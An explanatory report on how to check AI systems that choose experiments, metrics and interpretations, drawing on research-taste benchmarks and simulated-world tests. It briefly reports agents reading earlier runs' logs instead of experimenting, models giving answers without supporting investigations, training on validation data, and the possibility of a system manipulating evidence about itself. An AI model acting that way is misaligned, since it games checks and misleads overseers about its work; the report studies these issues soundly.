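# Verifying AI systems that choose experiments, research strategies and evaluation methods

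## What research decisions are and why they are harder to check than execution

A research decision is a choice about what to study, test, measure, conclude or abandon. Execution is carrying out a procedure that somebody has already chosen, such as writing the code, running the experiment or computing the result. Scientists do both and seldom need to tell them apart. The distinction matters when a person has to check an AI system's work, because the system may make the wrong decision and then execute it correctly.

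A language-model agent is a program that lets a language model act over many steps with tools such as a code editor. According to *rTaste* (2026), a study of how well such agents choose experiments, they can now carry out much of the empirical workflow, from literature search to written report. People still make most of the research decisions. A bad decision can waste a whole budget without leaving a bug to find, even when it is carried out correctly.

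### The decisions in one small project

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of experimental judgement, gives instructions for a sample project. A small language model with about 33.5 million parameters is trained on 500 million tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one). The researcher picks those tokens from a pool ten times as large, of raw web pages in nine languages, which contains news articles and forum threads as well as cookie notices, navigation menus and spam. The pool holds 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin and only 12 million of Zulu. The training script is fixed apart from a few settings, and the budget is 40 hours on a single Nvidia H100, a processor for AI work. The score is the model's average prediction error, or loss, on clean text it has not seen, with each language counting equally.

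The instructions supply the question and the measure of success ready-made. A team that started from nothing would face six choices, roughly in this order:

| Stage | The decision | The execution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question | Whether to work on the choice of training text at all, and not on the model's design | Downloading and loading the pool |
| Hypothesis | What to expect: perhaps that Zulu gains more from repeating its few pages than Mandarin loses from a smaller share | Counting tokens and duplicate pages in each language |
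| Experiment | Which run would be informative: perhaps equal shares for all nine languages, with no filtering | Building the selection, running the training script, logging the loss |
| Measure of success | Whether languages should count equally, by number of speakers or by amount of text | Running the scoring script |
| Reading of the result | Whether a small fall in the loss comes from the new selection or from chance | Reporting the nine losses and their mean |
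| Whether to continue | Whether the remaining hours should go to this idea or another | Launching or cancelling the next job |

The way the measure of success weights languages affects which training set a researcher chooses, even though it looks like a bookkeeping detail. If every language counts equally, Zulu determines a ninth of the score, though it supplies only about a quarter of one per cent of the pool. If languages were weighted by amount of text, a sensible researcher would nearly ignore Zulu. Running the scoring script carefully does not help determine which weighting is right.

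Interpreting a result takes a different kind of judgement. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human researchers first measured how much the score varied from run to run, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed (the number that determines a run's random choices). Both would have reported a given score correctly, so checking the reported scores would not reveal this difference in judgement.

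### Where execution stops

Jaffe and Sherburn wanted to score decisions alone, so they needed a working rule for separating decisions from execution. The model under test, the Researcher, only describes experiments and interprets the results. A separate model, the Coder, implements the experiments. The Coder may report what an experiment produced and which bugs it fixed, but it may not offer causal explanations, suggest next steps or try variants of its own. If a description lacks something important, the Coder must mark the experiment as failed and say what was missing. A monitoring model screens each description beforehand and rejects any so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions itself.

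The baseline in the sample project passes this screen. It gives every language about 55.5 million tokens, takes whole documents in pool order, and repeats the Zulu pages from the start until their share is full, going through them between four and five times in all. A competent stranger could build it without knowing its purpose, which is a fair general test of whether work counts as execution.

The test is imperfect because the Coder's rule covers only *significant* gaps and lets small ones through. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the example of automated red teaming, where an agent tries to provoke another model into bad behaviour. The agent has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to construct the test environment, how to interpret each transcript and how to present its findings,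 even though the work looks routine. Decisions like these occur at every level of a project, and someone who reviews only the main ones will miss most of them.

Still, the two ends have to be checked very differently. An auditor can use the Coder's code, settings and notes to reproduce the result and compare it with the description. A reviewer has nothing comparable to rerun for the choice to begin with equal shares, and can only judge whether the reasons for it are persuasive.

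Researchers use the term "research taste" for the ability to make good decisions of this sort before their outcomes are known. Jaffe and Sherburn divide it into deciding which problems are worth solving, which experiments are worth running and what to conclude from them. *rTaste* adds that an experiment is worth running only if its outcome is not obvious in advance and the researcher's expectation is accurate enough to act on. An agent can run every experiment correctly and still repeatedly choose experiments that don't meet this condition.

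To test taste, a checker needs a ground truth, an independent fact or judgement against which to score the decision. In the sample project, the ground truth is the loss on a test set that the Researcher never sees. The Researcher relies on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what one wants to know. Here the proxy is the loss on a second set of texts from the same source, which is about as good as proxies get. Proxies are much weaker in AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as intended, which Bowkis and colleagues work on. Researchers cannot safely put a powerful system where it could do serious harm and watch what happens, so they run honesty tests or study other models with deliberately built-in flaws. They must then judge how far the results apply to the system they are worried about.

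### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks from fuzzy ones, following a 2024 essay by the alignment researcher Jan Leike. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria of success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer meets them. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree, as they do over what a research paper implies. Tasks fall on a spectrum between the two, with most execution towards the crisp end.

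According to the essay *benchmarking real work*, a task can be fuzzy because its goal is unclear or because success is hard to establish even when the goal is clear. The weighting of the nine languages is an example of an unclear goal. A team that wants a rule for selecting text that also helps a model a thousand times larger has a clear goal, but it may have no means of training such a model to test the rule.

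Fuzzy tasks can still be checked when human judgement is reliable. People cannot easily write down what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but they recognise one well enough to grade a machine's answers. Checking is harder on what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise tasks, which are fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium through which light waves supposedly travelled. Physicists widely accepted it in the nineteenth century and abandoned it only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues say that the belief lacked supporting evidence, which is a little harsh, since every other wave then known travelled through a medium. But the example still supports their point, because a panel of the best physicists of 1880 would have wrongly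 agreed that research on the aether's properties was worth funding.

Agreement among reviewers therefore doesn't establish that they are correct. Adding reviewers helps when their errors differ, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel, but it doesn't correct a mistake they all share. Bowkis and colleagues place several research decisions in this harder class of shared mistakes: judging what a proxy result implies about the real target, combining pieces of evidence that rest on the same assumptions, and deciding how to divide resources among research directions. They argue that errors on such tasks could survive extensive human review.

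### Why the outcome does not settle the matter

One difficulty with judging a research decision by how the project turns out is that nobody sees the outcomes of the rejected options. A researcher who spends all 40 hours filtering out spam never learns what they would have gained by spending that time on a better mix of languages, so even a good final score cannot show that the choice was the best available.

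Feedback also comes late. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) notes that scientists must usually choose a direction before they have any reliable short-term objective, and they may not learn whether the direction was good until the project is over.

Luck also makes it harder to judge a research decision by its result. Two training runs that differ only in their random seed can end with different scores, so a poor idea can win a single comparison by chance.

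A checker could ask experts instead of waiting, but experts disagree. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced AI safety researchers scored competing research proposals. Before any discussion, their preferences between two proposals matched an estimated 53% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance.

Research decisions take up little working time, but they can have large consequences, since a choice of direction made in an afternoon can commit a team for months. In *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers. They spent relatively little time on high-level planning, but it was crucial to a project's productivity. All eight expected automation over the following five years to concentrate on implementation, such as coding and debugging, and not on forming hypotheses or analysing results. Leike, in a later essay, *Alignment is not solved*,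 likewise describes decisions based on taste as a very small fraction of the time his colleagues at Anthropic spend on alignment research.

Leike suggests a way to manage with mediocre research taste. Researchers could let models try many things, including some that a person with better taste would skip, then filter the findings and have the models replicate the most interesting ones several times. This seems right when experiments take few resources, and replication directly addresses the problem of lucky results. The approach helps less when each experiment takes many resources. Somebody also still has to judge which findings are interesting, and Leike himself describes research taste as something that "we don't know how to evaluate reliably".

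### What ordinary benchmarks leave out

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, and whoever builds it has to choose the questions and the metric. Two of the six decisions in the sample project are therefore made before the model starts work, and many benchmarks also specify the experiment. Tamkin, a machine-learning researcher, complained in a set of conference slides that the field had largely left it to benchmark creators to turn a vague aim into a measurable task. A high score on such a test is good evidence about execution but little evidence about whether the same system would have picked a question worth answering.

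Longer tasks bring back some of the research decisions. An agent with a clear but ambitious goal and a limited budget still has to set priorities, and *benchmarking real work* suggests testing fuzzy skills indirectly in this way. Jaffe and Sherburn object that end-to-end benchmarks combine taste and implementation in a single score, so a low score may reflect a foolish plan or a broken script. Other evaluations look only at finished papers, for instance by having a model predict which of them will gather more citations. Citations measure how other people received a paper, which is a loose proxy for the quality of the decision behind it, and they don't exist for projects that nobody pursued.

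Benchmarks also have a selection effect. Fuzzy tasks are hard to grade, so benchmarks tend to leave them out. Models seem to do best on tasks where they can tell for themselves whether they are making progress, and those tasks are easy to turn into benchmarks. *benchmarking real work* concludes that existing tests probably overstate what models can do on long projects, though it describes its evidence that models do worse on manually graded tasks as anecdotal.

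*TasteVal* goes further than most benchmarks in isolating decisions, but it still gives the model its problem and, normally, its metric. Jaffe and Sherburn removed the metric from four of their eight tasks for two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 5.0, so the models had to work out what to measure. The models' efficiency, measured by the computing time they needed relative to human experts who still had the metric, fell to 40% of its usual value for Opus 4.5 and 49% for Opus 5.0. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. If the effect is real, roughly half of these models' measured efficiency depended on being given the metric.

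## Working out which parts of a decision can be checked

Before checking whether a research decision was "good", a reviewer has to say in what respect. For example, the sample project began with equal shares for all nine languages. A reviewer could ask whether this choice led to a low loss in few hours, whether the Researcher had predicted the result, or whether the loss was worth lowering at all. The scoring script can show whether the loss was low, but no script or experiment can settle whether lowering it was worth 40 hours.

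Before choosing a verification method, a checker can work out which parts of a decision can be checked. They write down what the system chose, what other options it had and what it knew at the time. They then pick the property they need to judge and ask what independent fact would settle it, what it would take to obtain that fact and whether it will arrive before they have to act. If it won't, they can look for a proxy or a narrower question that they can answer in time.

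### Eight properties and their checks

| Property | Ground truth | Delay | Cost | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Efficiency towards a measured goal | Score on a held-out test, set against the computing time used | Hours to days | Moderate for a model, high for the human experts it is compared with | Whether the goal was the right one |
| Accuracy of predictions | Whether the predicted event happened | Until the experiment has run | Low, if the experiment was going to run anyway | Whether the experiment deserved running, since obvious results are easy to predict |
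| Quality against the rejected options | Results of the options that the system turned down | Until every option has run | At least one more experiment per option | Options that nobody thought of |
| Information gained | Improvement in the next action, exact only if the probabilities are known | Until the result is in | Low in a simulated world, high elsewhere | Whether the question mattered |
| Agreement with experts | The experts' stated preference, which stands in for quality | Hours to weeks | Hours of expert time | Mistakes that the experts share |
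| Validity of the chosen measure | The thing that the measure stands in for | Often years, sometimes for ever | High, and in alignment sometimes dangerous | Faults that nobody thought to test for |
| Completeness of the record | Logs that the system cannot alter | Almost none | Low, if logging began with the project | Reasons that nobody wrote down |
| Importance of the question | None at the time of the decision | Years | No fixed price | The worth of projects that nobody pursued |

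Two of these properties, the validity of the chosen measure and the importance of the question, have no good check. A checker can test a measure only against a better one, and if a better one were available, the system would usually have used it. Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the metric from the models but had it themselves, so they could see how well each model's homemade test predicted the real score, which nobody has outside such an exercise. Opus 4.5 mostly made its tests from its own training data, and these tests often predicted the real score poorly.

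Evaluations usually use what other researchers choose to study as a proxy for a question's importance. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares the whole set of proposals that a model writes with the work of a research community. Across more than 90,000 proposals, the models were far from matching that work closely. But a community can neglect an important question, and a model that proposed it would then score worse. *IdeaTaste* reports some evidence against this worry. In a blinded review, experts gave the lowest ratings to AI proposals whose ideas no human paper shared, though those experts may have the same blind spots as their field.

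Information gained and agreement with experts can be partly checked. Outside a simulated world, nobody knows the probabilities needed to calculate the information gained exactly. Agreement is easy to measure, but a system can agree with experts who are wrong. Experts also disagree with each other, and only some of their disagreements can be resolved by checking. Baig and colleagues recorded researchers discussing why they had scored the same proposals differently. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal, which rereading can correct. In 23%, they had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, which experiments could eventually settle. In another 21%, they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently, and experiments can't determine the right weights.

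The other four properties can be checked well under the right conditions, but the cost varies widely. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, an average run cost $282 with the best model as Researcher and $9,123 with a human expert. In *rTaste*, proposing five small experiments and running all of them cost about $15 with a single agent and $24 with a team of agents. Prices like these make it affordable to run every option when experiments are small, but they are little guide to the cost of checking a choice between two month-long training runs.

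Chance limits what even a good check can show. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments and measured each error relative to how much scores in the same project usually changed between experiments. Guessing that the score would stay the same gave an average error of 0.61 on this scale. They repeated 24 of the experiments nine times each with new random seeds, and estimated from this that a perfect forecaster would still have an error of at least 0.21. A checker who ignored this minimum would blame the forecaster for random variation.

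A system can also do well on one property without doing well on another. The agents in *rTaste* predicted the results of their own experiments better than a base-rate forecast, which gives every experiment the same average chance. Three auditing models then judged which of each agent's five experiments had been the most valuable. The agents' top choice matched the auditors' pick only 3 percentage points more often than the first experiment they had written down did (95% confidence interval −8 to 15). This interval doesn't rule out a useful skill at choosing experiments, but the agents' forecasts are not evidence of that skill.

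### Good decisions with bad outcomes

The quality of a decision depends on what the system could have known at the time. The quality of the outcome also depends on luck and on how well somebody carried the decision out. A checker who judges a decision by its outcome will mark down sensible risks that failed and reward careless ones that succeeded.

The agents in *rTaste* had to register an event in advance for every experiment, such as one method beating another by a set margin. Three reviewing models then judged the experiments by what their results implied about the hypothesis, rather than by whether the event happened. They judged that 50% of the sound experiments whose event did not happen still gave informative evidence, mostly against the hypothesis. Among the sound experiments whose event did happen, they judged 20% inconclusive. The exact percentages call for some caution because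 they rest on language models' judgements, with no human baseline.

In one case, four agents tested whether a language model's own prediction errors harm its output more than random errors of the same size. The reviewers read all four results as support for the idea. Three agents had set the margin for success at 5 percentage points and their results met it, while the fourth had set it at 8 points and its result fell short. Counting successes would have penalized the fourth agent for choosing a stricter test, and an agent trained on that count could improve its score by setting lower margins.

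### Value of information and regret

Decision theory offers a way to judge a choice of experiment without relying on how it turned out. An experiment's value of information is how much running it improves the expected outcome of the next action, before subtracting the resources it uses. An experiment that could not change the next action has zero value by this measure, however surprising its result. Regret is the value of the best available option minus the value of the one chosen.

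Suppose a team is deciding whether to adopt a new training method that it believes has a 0.3 probability of working. Adopting the method gains 100 units if it works and loses 50 if it doesn't, so adopting it untested is worth 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 50 = −5 units on average. Not adopting it is worth 0, so without a test the team should not adopt it.

The team can run one of two tests. Test X passes a working method 90% of the time and rejects a failing one 80% of the time. Test Y passes a working method 60% of the time but rejects a failing one 95% of the time. The team will adopt the method if it passes and drop it otherwise.

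| | Test X | Test Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Method works and passes | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 |
| Method fails but passes | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035 |
| Value of information | 0.27 × 100 − 0.14 × 50 = 20 | 0.18 × 100 − 0.035 × 50 = 16.25 |
| Cost of the test | 8 | 2 |
| Value after cost | 12 | 14.25 |
| Chance of a wrong answer | 0.03 + 0.14 = 17% | 0.12 + 0.035 = 15.5% |

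Test X gives more valuable information, but it costs 6 units more, so Y is the better choice. A team would have a regret of 2.25 if it ran X and 19.25 if it adopted the method untested.

Test Y still misleads the team in 15.5% of cases. In 12% it rejects a method that works, and in 3.5% it passes one that fails, which costs the team 52 units including the test. The figure to use in judging the decision is expected regret, which was zero because no available option had a higher expected value than Y given what the team knew. A reviewer who saw only one of these projects might conclude that the team had chosen a bad test, and regret calculated with hindsight would support that conclusion. A team that lost a working method through Y ended 2 units down when it could have gained 100, but it did not know that the method worked.

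The checker can also use the same numbers to work out the most that any test could be worth. A perfect test would let the team gain 100 units in the 30% of cases where the method works and lose nothing in the rest, so it would be worth 30 units on average. Any test that costs more than that is a mistake.

Which test is better depends heavily on the starting probability. If the team had good reason to believe that the method works with probability 0.6, adopting it untested would be worth 40. Adopting it would still be worthwhile even if it failed Test Y, so Y's information could not change the decision and would be worth nothing. Test X's information would still be worth 10, slightly more than its cost of 8, so X would be the better choice.

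An AI system that recommends Test Y can therefore get the arithmetic right and still give bad advice if its inputs are wrong, so each input needs its own check. A checker can estimate the tests' error rates by running them on methods already known to work or fail. The probability of 0.3 is harder to check, because the checker has to collect many forecasts near 0.3 and see whether about three in ten of the methods worked. The gain of 100 and the loss of 50 depend partly on what the team wants, so a checker cannot verify them from data alone. In a simulated world with known rules, the probabilities are given, and a checker can also score an experiment by its expected information gain, the average amount by which it reduces uncertainty.

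### How many decisions a verdict needs

Since luck affects single outcomes, a checker needs many decisions before they can judge the system that made them. Suppose that every decision is a choice between two options, that the checker always learns which option was better, and that the system picks it 60% of the time. A coin would pick it 50% of the time. Suppose also that the checker accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference, in either direction, where there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the test's power). The number of choices needed is then about

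n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194.

The 5% risk corresponds to 1.96 standard deviations and the 80% chance to 0.84. The square roots measure how much a single choice varies for the coin and for the system. The required number falls to 47 if the system is right 70% of the time and rises to 783 if it is right 55% of the time.

Ten choices are far too few to reliably distinguish a system that is right 60% of the time from a coin flip. The coin gets at least six right in 38% of attempts, and the system gets five or fewer right in 37%. To pass the same 5% test on ten choices, a system would need at least nine right, which the 60% system would do in less than 5% of attempts.

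The sample project contained six main decisions, so 194 decisions would take 33 such projects, even if each decision were a choice between two options with a known right answer. The number of projects needed is probably higher, because decisions within a project depend on one another. For example, a single poor choice of question at the start may make it look as if the team made six mistakes.

Existing tests have this limit. The benchmark of Baig and colleagues has 92 pairs of proposals. If the pairs were independent, a model that truly agreed with the experts 60% of the time would score detectably above chance only about half the time. But the pairs are drawn from 50 proposals, some of which appear in as many as ten pairs, so they are not independent. Baig and colleagues found that every model except Fable 5, an earlier version of Fable 5.1, scored within two standard deviations of chance,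 but several of those models could still be slightly better than chance.

More runs on the same few projects don't solve the problem. Jaffe and Sherburn ran each model six times on each task, and the best one, Opus 5.5, reached the experts' scores 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts did (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Most of that uncertainty comes from having only eight tasks, because a model's results often differ by orders of magnitude from one task to the next. They say they trust the trend across models more than any single model's figure. Similarly, *rTaste* produced 415 experiments from seven papers, and its confidence intervals use the paper as the unit.

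A handful of projects can therefore support only limited conclusions about a system's judgement. They can show that the system is capable of a particular fault, because one clear instance is enough. For example, Jaffe and Sherburn found runs in which a model had trained on the data reserved for validation. But success on the same few projects would be very weak evidence that the system chooses slightly better than chance or than an institution's own staff. An institution that needs to know this has to gather decisions from many separate projects, or use graded scores, which carry more information than a mark of right or wrong.

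### Whether the kind of research predicts how well people can check it

A checker would save effort if they could tell in advance, from the kind of research, how easily its decisions can be checked. A classification by the philosopher Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, might help. In "number go up" work, people ask whether a clear numerical measure improved, such as a model's error in predicting internet text. In normal science, they ask whether an experiment was well run, how to interpret it and what to try next, and they can test their answers against new data or check the mathematics. In conceptual work, such as philosophy or forecasting the long-term future, they can only think and argue. Carlsmith expects evaluation to be easiest in "number go up" work and hardest in conceptual work, where people have the weakest record of reaching agreement. He calls this classification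 highly simplified.

He defines the three kinds by how the work can be evaluated, regardless of the skills it took to produce. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics, so it does not count as conceptual work in this sense.

The classification predicts fairly well how far people can check finished research, but less well how far they can check the decisions behind it. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner turned alignment research into a task of improving scores. They had AI agents propose training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of failure that public benchmarks already measure, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Anyone with the benchmarks can check whether the scores improved, and with the best methods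 they did. But Anthropic cautions in its summary of the work that such evaluations are only proxies for misalignment in the real world. People can use the scores to check how efficient a method is, but checking whether the benchmarks are valid measures is as hard as before.

Normal science fits the prediction less well. The proposals that Baig and colleagues used all concern empirical AI safety research, which Carlsmith expects people to evaluate about as well as physics or biology. Yet the researchers' first preferences matched hardly more often than chance. Nobody had carried out the proposals, so the researchers could only think and argue about them. That made their task conceptual by Carlsmith's definition, which depends on whether empirical tests are available by the time somebody has to evaluate the work. A choice between two experiments can therefore be conceptual before they are run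 and become normal science once the results are in.

Empirical fields also differ in how reliably they correct their mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues observe that repeated testing works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology. They argue that alignment research cannot rely on repeated testing at all, because an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone found the error. Carlsmith is more hopeful about the empirical part of alignment research, because researchers can experiment on models quickly and examine their internals. But he agrees with Bowkis and colleagues that researchers may not get a second attempt after a mistake in a safety assessment. His optimism is therefore better justified for decisions whose errors would show up in a later experiment than for the decision to release a system.

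People can check some parts of conceptual work. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three tests of conceptual reasoning. In one of them, models rate 1,461 arguments against short position texts on subjects such as philosophy and AI risk, and are scored on how closely their ratings match those of human experts. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that reports the scores, agreement among the experts implies that the best attainable correlation is about 0.85. That is high for a field whose questions are supposedly impossible to settle. However, one researcher rated nearly all the arguments, and the raters discussed large disagreements and revised their ratings. Judging whether one argument succeeds is also a narrower task than deciding which question deserves a year of work.

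The other two tests don't rely on expert opinion. One looks for inconsistency. A model that gives "A and B" a higher probability than "A" alone has made a mistake, whether or not A is true. Consistent beliefs can still be wrong, but Cooper and colleagues reasonably treat inconsistency as a reason for distrust. The other test has 407 decision theory questions with right answers, and Fable 5 answered 98% of them correctly. A checker faced with a conceptual decision can look for parts that can be checked in these ways, such as two of the system's estimates that contradict each other, before relying on general opinion.

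When a decision contains no such part, Carlsmith suggests examining the process that produced the answer as well as the answer. A reader who cannot follow a string theory textbook can still consider its authors' reputation and the peer review. A checker can train an AI system on easy problems, test whether its performance carries over to harder ones that people can still grade, and use the result to estimate its performance on problems they cannot grade. Carlsmith notes that this fails if the system deliberately manipulates the evidence about how it will behave elsewhere.

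## Testing experiment choice in simulated worlds with known rules

Simulation is the least resource-intensive way to test a system that chooses experiments, since each experiment takes only a little computation. The tester hides the rules of a simulated world, gives the system some instruments, often limits how much it can experiment, and lets it decide what to try and when to stop. The tester then scores what the system learned and how many experiments it needed. Because the tester knows the rules, they can also calculate how informative each experiment was likely to be.

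### Expected information gain

Suppose exactly one of eight chemicals turns a solution blue, and each is equally likely to be the one. The system may add any mixture of them and see whether the solution turns blue. In information theory, eight equally likely possibilities amount to log₂ 8 = 3 bits of uncertainty. An experiment's expected information gain is the uncertainty before it minus the expected uncertainty after it.

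| | Add four chemicals together | Add one chemical alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Candidates left afterwards | 4 or 4 | 7 or 1 |
| Expected uncertainty afterwards | log₂ 4 = 2 bits | 7/8 × log₂ 7 + 1/8 × 0 = 2.46 bits |
| Expected information gain | 1 bit | 0.54 bits |
| Share of the best available | 100% | 54% |

An experiment with only two possible results can yield at most 1 bit. Adding one chemical alone yields 0.54 bits, so a system that chooses this experiment has a regret of 0.46 bits. Three well-chosen mixtures always identify the right chemical, whereas testing the chemicals one at a time takes 4.4 experiments on average and sometimes seven.

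The single chemical turns the solution blue one time in eight, but this luck does not raise the expected information gain, which is an average over all possible results. The measure also accounts for unreliable instruments. If the colour test were wrong 10% of the time, adding four chemicals would yield only 0.53 bits, slightly less than a reliable test of one chemical. But unlike value of information, expected information gain counts every bit equally, whether or not it could change what anyone does next.

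*BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied this measure to language models in ten simulated settings, including the spread of a disease, the growth of dugongs and people's choices between immediate and delayed rewards. The unknowns in these settings are mostly continuous quantities such as an infection rate, so the program must estimate the gain. It draws many possible values of the unknowns, simulates a result for each, and measures how much better each result fits the values that produced it than it fits the others. An agent's regret is the gap between the expected gain of its experiment and that of the best of 100 random experiments.

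GPT-4o had the lowest regret of the six models tested, all now old. Qwen-2.5-32B had higher regret but still predicted well in some settings, so good predictions did not guarantee good choices of experiment. Telling the models what they were studying often made their predictions worse after ten experiments, in some cases because they made a strong assumption and did not revise it.

This way of scoring has two weaknesses. Where good experiments are rare, 100 random ones may include none, which would make the agent look better than it is. The calculation also assumes the true form of the hidden model, which the agent may not know. An agent that sensibly uses an experiment to find out whether growth levels off could lose points for not measuring the growth rate more precisely. Some of the settings lack a clear hidden rule. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), a later study that used BoxingGym, left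 out two of the ten settings because a language model plays the human participants in them.

### ARIA's benchmark of AI scientists

The UK's research funding agency ARIA (Advanced Research and Invention Agency) wanted to know whether AI systems could discover rules they had not met in training. Rowstron and Chadha (2026) built an agent called Albert to test this, and describe it in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* Albert can run on different language models and divides the work into roles. An Explorer makes the first observations. A Theorist proposes several hypotheses with experiments to test them, a Director chooses which to test or decides to stop, and a Technician carries out the chosen experiment. A Chronicler summarises old records when they become too long. Because the research decisions are recorded separately, a reader can often tell a bad hypothesis from a bad choice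 of experiment or weak execution.

In the main test, Albert enters five virtual worlds: chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and one about cause and effect. Each world has three to six instruments and about five hidden rules that differ from those on Earth. Rowstron and Chadha keep the details secret so that they do not end up in training data. Albert has up to 24 hours to submit a theory. Each model gets three runs in each world, and only its best run counts. Language models count how many rules the theory states correctly, and people have checked many of these counts.

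OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found all five rules in chemistry and all but one in the causal world. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found every causal rule but only two in chemistry. Neither found more than three of the five rules in each of the ecology, physics and genetics worlds, and no model found some of the rules there. If every world has exactly five rules, GPT-5.5 found at most 18 of the 25 and Gemini 3.5 Flash at most 16. Rowstron and Chadha report a significant increase in scores over about six months of model releases.

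These scores are generous because they take the best of three runs. A model that fully solved a world in 30% of its runs would do so at least once in three runs 66% of the time, so its best score is a poor guide to what a user should expect from a single run. The scoring also ignores false rules. A theory with three true rules and two invented ones gets the same mark as a theory with only the three true ones, although a laboratory that acted on the first would waste work on the invented rules. Rowstron and Chadha acknowledge this and would like to add penalties for false claims.

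In some early runs, agents could see logs or working directories from previous attempts, and they sometimes tried to read these instead of rediscovering the rules by experiment. Rowstron and Chadha do not regard this as cheating in a moral sense, since old logs are relevant evidence for anyone trying to solve the problem. But an agent that copies a rule from a log gets credit for experiments it never chose, so they isolated the runs and restricted memory. They also recommend an audit trail that shows which observation came from which experiment. A checker could use this trail to reject any claimed discovery that does not rest on the agent's own experiments.

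In ARIA's other test, Alloy, the agent has to make the best possible material instead of identifying rules. It adjusts 40 ingredients without knowing how they interact. Each experiment returns noisy measurements of four properties, including hardness and conductivity, but the final score uses the simulator's noise-free values, so an agent that trusts one lucky measurement loses points. The first 15 experiments carry no penalty, and later ones reduce the score.

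Two OpenAI and two Google models each made 50 attempts in every configuration. Surprisingly, letting them write code or remember strategies from earlier runs did not automatically help much. When the models could write code, Gemini 3.1 produced the best materials on average but used about 159 experiments, compared with about 35 for GPT-5.4. Which of the two chose experiments better depends on the price of an experiment, which Rowstron and Chadha had to set themselves.

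### Separating the choice of experiments from their analysis

The number of rules an agent discovers depends on both how well it chooses experiments and how well it interprets the results. Evaluators can separate these skills by having the agent analyze experiments it did not choose.

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tests experiment choice in 22 simulated worlds with unusual laws of motion, some of which contain invisible particles or extra dimensions. An agent normally decides where to place test particles and when to measure them. In a second version of the test, the program places the particles at random. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which solved 26% of the worlds per attempt, and GPT-5.5, which solved 22%, both did better with their own experiments than with random ones. The open-source models did about equally well with either. Their choices were apparently no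 more useful than random ones, though a model that could not analyse the data would show the same pattern however well it chose its experiments.

Random experiments are a low standard for judging an agent's choices. *SciGame* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' own choices with experiments fixed in advance, using laws from recent papers in physics and other fields, altered so that memory would not help. Each model made 72 attempts under each condition. GPT-6 Astra recovered the exact law 7 times from four preset observations and 12 times when it chose its own experiments. GPT-5.6 Terra's count fell from 6 to 1. The two conditions are not directly comparable because agents that chose for themselves had no fixed limit on experiments, so Astra's gain may come from having more data. Terra could also have collected as much data as it wanted, so it probably chose poorly or stopped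 too soon, though with such small counts chance may also have contributed.

With a limit of eight observations and a looser standard of success, even Astra did better with the preset experiments, solving 65% of tasks compared with 31% when it chose its own. The 31% probably understates Astra's skill, because it counts only the tasks Astra had solved by its eighth experiment, and nobody had told it to finish by then.

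A tester can also supply good evidence and see whether the agent draws the right conclusion. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) asks agents to find the direct causes of an outcome among variables with meaningless names. Suppose A affects the outcome only by changing B. Someone who changes A and lets B vary will see the outcome change and may take A for a direct cause. If they hold B fixed, changing A has no effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified all the direct causes in 14 of 15 worlds when it received experiments that held the other variables fixed, and in 9 when the experiments let them vary.

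When agents had to design the experiments themselves, they often drew conclusions too early. Across 3,779 attempts by 13 models, Liu and colleagues attribute 94.5% of the errors to missing or inadequate evidence rather than its interpretation. However, they assign each error to the earliest step that failed, so an agent that never tested a variable had no chance to misread the result. The percentage shows where agents first go wrong, but not whether they would have analysed better evidence correctly.

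The experiment records also showed that some models gave correct answers without carrying out the investigations needed to support them, which a checker who saw only the answers would have missed. With a budget 125 times larger, one agent's rate of fully correct answers rose from 17% to 78%, but it still held the other variables fixed in only 15% of its attempts. The two weakest models in one comparison named exactly the right set of causes in 13% and 33% of worlds, although they had properly settled only 2% and 5% of the possible causes.

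Giving agents a written five-step procedure for experimenting helped somewhat. It led three models to run properly controlled experiments for the first time, and they then found all the direct causes in 87%, 73% and 40% of worlds. GPT-6 Astra, which ran such experiments without being told to, did so in 100%.

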